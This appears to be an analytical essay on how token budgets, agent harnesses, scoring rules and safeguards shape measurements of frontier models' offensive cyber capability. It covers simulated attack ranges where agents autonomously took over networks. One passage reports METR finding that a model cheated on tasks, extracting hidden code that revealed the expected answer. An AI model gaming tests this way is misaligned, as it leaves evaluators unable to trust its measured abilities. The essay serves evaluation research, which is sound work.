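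The Zero Energy range results are useful because they do not depend on the six long exercises. The Jakarta Post reports that after that test, AISI called the rate of progress since April 2026 "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow. This strengthens the case that security capabilities improved faster than the earlier trend, although one range is not enough to estimate a new doubling time.

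In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on the research tasks its staff give to agents. At 80% success, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is not a clean test of the models, because staff choose which tasks to delegate and may choose differently as agents improve, but it is a reason to doubt that a doubling time measured on tidy tasks applies to a whole job.

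### What a steady trend can do

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, argued in May 2026 that Mythos was close to the existing trend. The small change in METR's doubling time and the steadiness of the broad index support him, but AISI's security results do not. Marcus also has reason to be wary of relying on METR's result, because he had already criticized its method. In 2025, *The latest AI scaling graph* praised the care put into METR's tasks but called the graph's premise flawed and questioned the use of human time as a measure of difficulty.

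He may be right about Mythos, but a model can be exactly on trend and still be the first that is good enough for a particular purpose. Suppose the agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 has successors whose horizons double every four months. Agents would then cross different users' thresholds at different times, without any change in the trend. A defender might decide to act once an agent has a 10% chance of completing an attack that takes an expert eight hours. That requires a horizon of 53 minutes, which the trend passed nearly five months ago. A testing firm might insist on an 80% chance before leaving eight-hour jobs to an agent. That requires a horizon of 32 hours, which the trend would take another 16 months to reach.

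Under the working definition used here, steady quantitative improvements alone would then give the firm a qualitative one. Whether Mythos broke from the trend matters for forecasting the next model, but much less for an organisation that has to defend itself against Mythos.

Forecasting when models will cross a threshold also requires knowing how hard the task is for them, and the time a human needs is only a rough measure of that. AISI had been tracking the trend in security for more than a year when models solved Zero Energy, but the speed of progress still surprised the institute.

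## How token budgets, agent software and scoring rules change the comparison

When AISI raised the token limit on its security tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. At AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a gain that large would take about a year of new model releases, but here it came from the same model. The measured gap between two models therefore also depends on the token budget, the agent software and what the graders count as a success.

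### What a larger budget adds

McFadyen and colleagues measured how the token budget affected the results of 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six Anthropic and OpenAI models from May 2025 to March 2026 attempted five benchmarks outside security. Models could submit many answers per run. In five runs per task, the harness marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and in another five it only acknowledged the answer. When a conversation grew too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaced the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. For security, the researchers reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on The Last Ones. Those models always received feedback on whether they had succeeded.

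The study's token budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual defaults, although some published tests of the two software benchmarks had allowed more than half the study's budget. The table shows the average gain between the top of the usual range and the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
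| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench is misleadingly small because the budget rose by less than half a doubling. It corresponds to about nine points for a tenfold increase.

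McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as nearly flat if, at the token limit, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, the curves for all six models were nearly flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. None of the six flattened this much on TerminalBench, and none of the ten did on the capture-the-flag tasks, even at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the oldest and newest of the five models, levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

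AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long also needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model it tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's earlier study with the security firm Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

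### Do newer models use the extra tokens better?

McFadyen and colleagues separately measured whether newer models at these large budgets solved more tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens. They called a task "unlocked" if a model solved it in at least two of its runs, and measured reliability as the share of successful runs on unlocked tasks. They estimated by regression that the newest model was 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to unlock a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty. On unlocked tasks, the newest model's success rate was 22 percentage points higher, and it used about a quarter as many output tokens per solution.

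Newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, and saved tokens on four of the six.

Older models may already have been able to solve some of the newly unlocked tasks occasionally. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has an 8% chance of unlocking a task in five attempts, while one that succeeds in 60% has a 91% chance. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection, which the averages don't show.

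### Two curves that part

An evaluator might give an old and a new model the same practice network and record the share of runs that reach the goal within each token budget.

| Token budget | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2% | 2% |
| 5 million | 3% | 6% |
| 10 million | 4% | 18% |
| 20 million | 5% | 38% |
| 40 million | 5% | 56% |

With ten runs at 2.5 million tokens, each release has an 82% chance of failing all ten, and the evaluator would probably report that neither can do the task. This small budget hides a qualitative change, because at 40 million tokens the new release succeeds in more than half of its runs while the old one still nearly always fails.

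An evaluator can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the evaluator compared the new release at 2.5 million tokens with the same release at 40 million, its success rate would appear to rise from 2% to 56%. A developer that tests its latest model with a large token budget, but copies an older model's score from a test with a smaller one, risks reporting the effect of the larger budget as progress.

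OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra achieved its goal in 39% of attempts on a set of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. A footnote attributes Sol's low score to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns and gives 11.5% for a test in which Sol hit fewer limits, which would cut the ratio to 3.4. However, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the higher figure used a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy. Astra is clearly better in either comparison, but the size of its lead depends on which version of Sol is the right comparison.

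Equal budgets prevent the second mistake but not the first, since the two releases in the example also look equal when both get 2.5 million tokens. The evaluator needs the whole curve, or at least enough of it to see whether it is still rising. The choice of budget also affects estimates of how fast the field is moving. For models from the past year, AISI's security trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget to 2.9 months at the larger one.

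Dividing the same token budget into shorter runs can also change the result. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 42% to 61% with the shorter runs. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse. Newer models tended to gain less from the split on all five benchmarks. Testing models with many short attempts may therefore make old and new models look more alike than testing them with one long attempt.

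### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level is scored by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the agent takes, then squaring the result, with a cap of 100%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. An agent that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human baseline each time would score 63% overall.

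GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure for comparing models from different developers.

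Both scores are the best of six levels of reasoning effort. Astra's results ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so chance may explain some oddities, such as Astra scoring higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. But chance is very unlikely to explain the 34-point gap between the best Standard score and the worst adapter score. The best adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

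OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. Sol used the Standard harness and Astra used a different one, as OpenAI disclosed in a footnote. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without this caveat. Astra scores 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the change of harness accounts for 37 points of the 92-point gap. The remaining 55 points are still a very large gain.

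The Standard harness had also lowered the older model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with one sixth as many output tokens, when the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. Without retained reasoning, Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move. These scores are not directly comparable with the 7.8%, which comes from a separate, semi-private set of games. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private set, but Sol scored lower, so there is no obvious way to convert one score into the other.

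OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the two settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product. That is a good argument for customers of those products. ARC Prize wants to know what a model can do with minimal help, and giving every model the same interface makes them easier to compare. But the same interface may disadvantage some models more than others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. A harness that discards reasoning could also have contributed to ZeroPath's difficulty with reasoning models.

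Retaining a model's reasoning is a general aid, unlike software written for a particular game. In a test with Duke University, a hand-built harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. An evaluator who saw only the first result might credit the model with a new ability that came from the harness's designers.

### What counts as a success

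McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submitted answers was correct. This is realistic for an agent that can test an exploit and see whether it works, but less so for a doctor who asks for advice and cannot tell which of several answers is right. When the researchers instead counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

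GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating made it harder to choose how to score the model, and METR calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways.

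| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a long task, succeeds in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. In METR's data, cheating occurred on several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon. Discarding the runs with cheating left some of those tasks with no results, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

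The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The model's rank also depends on the estimate used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

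METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success overestimates what the model could do in ordinary work, where there is no hidden file containing the answer. METR also believes that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so another evaluator could apply the same rule with different wording and get a different time horizon.

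METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. This is a reasonable judgement about the model's likely risks, but because it relies on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that Sol was on the trend.

### Ability and what a customer receives

A test can measure a model's ability fairly and still overstate what customers can do with the released product. OpenAI tested Astra's ability to exploit known flaws with its production safeguards switched off. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol. The version OpenAI launched reviews code for flaws and helps fix them, but refuses to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for defenders through a separate programme.

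Refusals complicate comparisons between developers too. On ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, the scores OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. On a medical benchmark, when Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5, so the result reflects both models. OpenAI left both recent Fable models out of three science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions.

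If a model refuses a share *r* of runs regardless of their difficulty and finishes a share *p* of the rest, the customer's success rate is *p*(1 − *r*). Suppose a new release refuses 40% of a testing firm's jobs and finishes 60% of the rest, while the old release refuses 5% and finishes 45% of the rest. The firm would get 36% of its jobs done with the new release and 43% with the old one, so the old release would be the better purchase even though it is less capable.

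Safeguards can also interrupt a job partway through. OpenAI warns that its checks may pause or stop legitimate security work. If a check had a 2% chance of stopping the agent at each of 32 steps, it would halt nearly half of the runs that would otherwise have finished.

A government assessing a model's danger has good reason to test it without safeguards, because an attacker may find a way around them. A buyer should test the exact product it would use and count refusals and interruptions as failures. Under the working definition, anyone making a claim based on either test must say whether the safeguards were on.

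### When cost per success is the better unit

Developers charge different prices per token, so runs with equal token budgets can differ in cost. A buyer may therefore prefer to compare cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular proposed this measure for estimating whether security tasks are economically feasible. AISI recommends calculating it at several budgets. Cost per success is lowest at an intermediate budget. With a small budget, the total cost is divided among few successes. With a very large one, much of the money goes to runs that are already following an approach that won't work.

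In the two-curve example, if runs stop as soon as they succeed, the new release uses roughly 124 million tokens per success with a budget of 2.5 million, 43 million with a budget of 20 million, and 48 million with a budget of 40 million. A buyer who can retry would therefore do best with a budget of about 20 million per run, even though a single run is more likely to succeed at 40 million. For the old release, larger budgets only increase the tokens used per success, from 124 million to more than 700 million.

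Staff time may cost more than running the model. Suppose the old release costs $4 per run and succeeds 20% of the time, while the new one costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time. The old release is cheaper per success, at $20 against $25. If someone must also spend $10 worth of time checking each run, the new release becomes cheaper per success, at $50 against $70.

A more expensive model may need a much higher success rate to match a cheaper model's cost per completed task. TNW reports that Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol at maximum effort in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. At that ratio, if Sol completed 40% of a firm's tasks, Astra would have to complete 70% to cost the same per completed task. The ratio may differ in security work, where OpenAI reports that Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol.

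Cost per success suits tasks that are safe to retry and whose successes are easy to recognise, such as an attack on the simulated network Zero Energy. It is less useful when a failed attempt can damage a system or alert a defender, unless the evaluator can put a price on the harm. It also cannot rank two models that have never succeeded, even if one came close.

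## Simulated network attacks that earlier models could not finish

Cyber ranges are simulated networks where evaluators can see how far each run got, so they can often tell which of two models came closer even when both fail every run. AISI has used them to track agents' progress from partial attacks to complete ones.

### Two ranges with a planted route

In The Last Ones, the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database in a small company's network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has around 20 machines in four parts. The agent starts inside it without login credentials, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to reach the database. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the 32 steps form nine milestones, and that an agent gets credit for each milestone it reaches even if it doesn't finish.

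Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that operate physical machinery. AISI built a vulnerable route into both ranges for the agent to find, and nobody defends either network.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. It found that performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress, and it found no plateau. An older model that stopped halfway might therefore have gone further with more tokens, though each extra step would have needed more tokens than the one before. No model finished either range. The best run, by Claude Opus 4.6, completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones.

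### The first completed attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Most of the difference between those averages comes from the three successful runs. They account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. A difficult stretch in the second half of the range may have stopped most runs by both models, with Mythos Preview sometimes able to get past it. Or Opus 4.6 may have been unlucky. By the compounding formula, if every step were equally hard, an agent that averages 16 steps would finish about a fifth of its runs and fail five in a row about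 30% of the time. The pass rate at each step would help to separate these explanations.

The result was a first solve, but three successes in ten runs do not make it a dependable one.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. With so few runs, either result alone could be due to chance, but together they make a real improvement more likely. Because both checkpoints had the same name, claims about Mythos Preview's abilities should specify which one the evaluator tested.

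The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty. The newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower and 6 of 10 on The Last Ones. If all steps within a range were equally hard, these results would imply a success rate per step of about 84% on Cooling Tower and about 98% on The Last Ones. A typical step in Cooling Tower was therefore much harder for the checkpoint than a typical step in The Last Ones.

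OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder first reported that it did so in two of ten runs, and AISI later put the figure at three. The model did not finish Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten runs are too few to rank GPT-5.5 against either checkpoint of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, but its completions show that finishing it does not require an ability unique to Anthropic's model.

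### A hardened network without a planted route

After Mythos Preview's success, AISI built a series of harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and followed many standard defensive practices.

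The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

The agents had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. As proof, they had to submit an administrator's secret credential, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI told them the objective but gave no hints, and they had no internet access.

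AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. If that run is counted as a failure, the model succeeded in 11 of 12 runs.

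Several headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that AISI spent those months building it. The comparison therefore does not show how long a human attacker would need to break in.

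The two Astra models succeed so often that Zero Energy can't show which is more likely to reach the goal, but it does show that the newer model needed about 60% less time and money. This is a quantitative improvement on a task that its predecessor could already do reliably.

### Why did GPT-5.6 Sol fail?

The gap between Sol and the Astra models is very unlikely to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, three failures against GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes would have a p-value of about 0.002.

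It is harder to tell whether Sol lacked the ability to solve the range. According to Thesis9, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If Sol needed twice as many tokens for the same work, a budget of 100 million would be enough for Astra's median run but too small for Sol.

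A record of Sol's progress would help, but it would be harder to interpret than one from The Last Ones, where evaluators can count steps along the planted route. Two agents could take different paths, and the one that had broken into more machines might still be further from the goal.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that Sol did not solve Zero Energy under AISI's conditions. To establish that Sol could not solve it, AISI would have to show that Sol's success rate stayed near zero over many runs and with much larger budgets.

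### AISI's failed forecast

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But two did so the first time AISI used the range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for "a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

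The forecast probably failed both because models improved faster than expected and because the range was easier than its designers thought. A misconfigured router gave the agents more access than AISI had intended, so the range they solved was easier than the one the forecast was about. AISI also cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so no one can convert the failed forecast into months of unexpected progress.

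AISI's other forecasts are better evidence of unusually fast progress. According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, and models still improved faster than it predicted. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that AISI was underestimating the models, not just misjudging one range.

### How new was the behaviour?

According to Help Net Security, the Astra models did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They tested their own hypotheses and combined what they learned from different parts of the network.

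AISI said its results supported OpenAI's classification of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the framework OpenAI uses to judge dangerous capabilities. According to Thesis9, one criterion for this rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The lack of internet access, as well as the lack of a planted route, may explain some of the novelty. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute let agents go online to download the tools they needed in tests on two ranges in July 2026. The agents on Zero Energy could not do this, so they had more reason to build or repair tools themselves.

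A fairer way to test whether the behaviour is new would be to run older models on Zero Energy and look for it in their failed runs. If Sol also formed and tested hypotheses but drew the wrong conclusions, Astra's improvement would be that it does this kind of research well enough to succeed. If Sol only tried familiar methods and gave up, the behaviour would be new. In either case, the evaluator should report the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared.

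Engadget quotes AISI as inferring from this novel behaviour that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it reported. The perfect scores are consistent with that. AISI also calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", but that floor applies to the range as the models encountered it, and they might have done worse on the range AISI meant to build.

### Limits on the comparison between models

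AISI switched off the safeguards of all three models, so safeguard refusals cannot explain why Sol failed. AISI also tested them on the same small network with the same weaknesses.

The misconfigured router is a more serious problem because it let the agents skip the opening part of the attack. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the agents began from "a position of assumed compromise", though they still had no login credentials. If the skipped part would have stopped all three models, the intended range would have shown no difference between them. The error could also have widened the gap if the Astra models used the extra access and Sol did not, in which case part of Astra's advantage would have been recognising the opportunity.

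All three models came from OpenAI, so the test cannot rank developers. AISI had not tested Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, though it expects to test other developers' models in the future. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Astra models proved far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths in the test. They may be more capable, but the published comparison uses Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, an easier range.

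### Limits on what the result means for real networks

The other limits mainly affect how well the results predict performance outside the test. According to Thesis9, OpenAI said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Customers using the public version will therefore probably see a lower success rate than AISI measured.

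Zero Energy was also less secure in some ways than a well-maintained network. Help Net Security reports that AISI turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and that the systems' security updates dated from before September 2026. Those protections and newer updates might have blocked some of the routes the agents used. The older updates would affect the comparison between models only if Astra's training had covered flaws that Sol's had not.

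The network's size makes the result harder to interpret. Zero Energy had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations accumulate, so an attacker had fewer places to search but also fewer ways in.

The goal was also narrow, because an agent succeeded once it had the administrator's credential. The test did not measure whether it could keep its access or do damage. The biggest omission was a security team. Automated defences were running, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts.

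### Which results were changes in kind?

The table applies the four meanings of qualitative change to each completed range.

| Result | First solve | Dependable success | Completion without help | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | Yes | No | Yes, from inside the network | Not established |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | No | No | Yes, from inside the network | Not established |
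| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, Cooling Tower, 3 of 10 | Yes | No | Yes, from inside the network | Not established |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | No, but OpenAI's first | No | Yes, from inside the network | Not established |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy, 11 of 11 | Yes, in the same test as GPT-6.2 | Yes, without defenders | Yes, with unintended access | Yes, for AISI's ranges |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | Yes, in the same test as GPT-6 | Yes, without defenders | Yes, with unintended access | Yes, for AISI's ranges |

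GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research systems in 12 of 12 runs without human help, using a median of 73 million tokens. The safeguards were off, nobody defended the network, and the agents had more access than intended. It is fair to call these results dependable for most purposes, although twelve successes in a row do not rule out occasional failures.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

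The NCSC called the result a significant step up. Peter Haigh, its deputy technology chief, wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves, according to Help Net Security. The tests on the range were not enough to establish this, and he based his judgement partly on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

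This is compatible with his warning that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, because a model could fail against most well-defended companies and still succeed against many badly maintained ones. The NCSC can better judge how common badly maintained companies are than AISI can from a simulation, but the estimate is still a judgement, not a measured success rate.

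Haigh also expects safeguards to offer only temporary protection. He cited AISI reporting that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the leading models, and so he expected open models to reach capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Their developers cannot stop users from removing the safeguards, so AISI's results with safeguards off would then be a better guide to what ordinary attackers could do.

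Haigh thought attacks by these models would be detectable, according to Diario TI, but detection helps only if defenders respond in time. Zero Energy could not test whether they would.

### Adding defenders

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because models have become too capable for simpler tests. AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges. It also plans to test the next version of Zero Energy with one starting position outside the network and one inside, which would measure the ability to get in separately from the ability to reach the goal afterwards.

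With defenders present, an agent's speed could decide whether it succeeds. Suppose a company's security team reviews alerts once a day and shuts out any intruder it finds. At the median times AISI measured, a GPT-6 Astra attack would last through at least one review, while a GPT-6.2 Astra attack that began soon after a review would finish before the next. The newer model's shorter running time is only a quantitative improvement on an undefended range, but it could become a qualitative one in this case. The measured times may not apply directly to defended networks, because an agent trying to avoid notice might have to work more slowly.

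Agents in *AgentCyberRange* left warning signals when defences were active, so an evaluator would need to know whether newer models leave fewer of them and whether a human team acts on those signals before the agent reaches its goal. On a defended network, an agent that leaves many signals could do worse than one that leaves few, even if the first always succeeds on an undefended network and the second succeeds there only half the time.

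Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. Based on the Zero Energy figures, twelve median-length runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 185 hours and cost about $2,000 in model usage. Three people watching every run would spend a combined 550 working hours or more, and testing an older, slower model for comparison could take much longer.

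The defenders would also learn from each attack. If they faced all of the old release's runs first, they would have more practice when they faced the new release, and its improvement would look smaller than it was. Evaluators should therefore alternate the two releases without telling the defenders which one they are facing.

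## The same models on short exercises, long scenarios and real software

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's Zero Energy range and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, but the two models are almost level on some short exercises. The security company Irregular tested both on short exercises, long scenarios and real products, and its results show how much the measured gap depends on the kind of test.

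### Irregular's three suites

The short exercises, called Atomic Challenges, each have a single objective. They cover network attacks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion (avoiding detection by security tools). Even a challenge that Irregular grades as medium takes several steps, such as combining vulnerabilities.

Irregular bases its long scenarios on real incidents, according to its *CyScenarioBench*. The company works out which choices the attackers had and what each depended on, then recreates similar situations in new simulated networks. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who may be fooled. The agent has to choose a route, keep track of what it has done and recover from its own mistakes.

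The third suite, described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, uses real databases, browsers, phones and other products. Irregular sets an objective and a starting position, but plants no flaw and does not know the solution when it writes the challenge. An agent proves success by recovering a hidden value. Some challenges use an old version of a product with a known vulnerability, while others require the agent to find a new vulnerability.

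The table combines the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with Sol's earlier scores from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the number of scenarios Sol solved in the later comparison.

| Test | Sol, earlier assessment | Sol, compared with Astra | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exercises: network attacks | 98% | 94% | 100% |
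| Short exercises: vulnerability research and exploitation | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Short exercises: evasion | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios: average success | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| Long scenarios: solved at least once | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Real products: challenges solved | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Sol's scores on the short exercises fell by four to six points between the two assessments. Astra's one-point lead in evasion is therefore negligible, and its six-point lead in network attacks is no larger than the change in Sol's scores. Only its 15-point lead in vulnerability research is clearly larger than that change.

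On real products, Sol's score rose between the assessments, but the set of challenges had also changed. Irregular warns that even an unchanged challenge can become easier once someone publishes the flaw, so it compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. On the same version, Astra's success rate was two and a half times Sol's. Comparing Astra's result with Sol's earlier one would overstate the increase as roughly fourfold, from 10% to 38%.

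Irregular did this work with OpenAI and, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the results. OpenAI's system card repeats the figures but doesn't independently confirm them. But Irregular does not report a large improvement with every release, as it had judged Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5.

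### What the short exercises missed

GPT-5.5 had solved every Atomic Challenge before Sol or Astra came out, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Like ZeroPath's first benchmark, the network and vulnerability exercises left little room for a better model to score higher.

The long scenarios were hard enough to show the difference between the models. They also test more than the separate skills. If a scenario were simply a chain of eight exercises, an agent with an 85% chance of success on each would complete it 27% of the time, which happens to match Sol's average. But an agent that never failed an exercise would always complete the chain, and Astra completed only 59% of its attempts.

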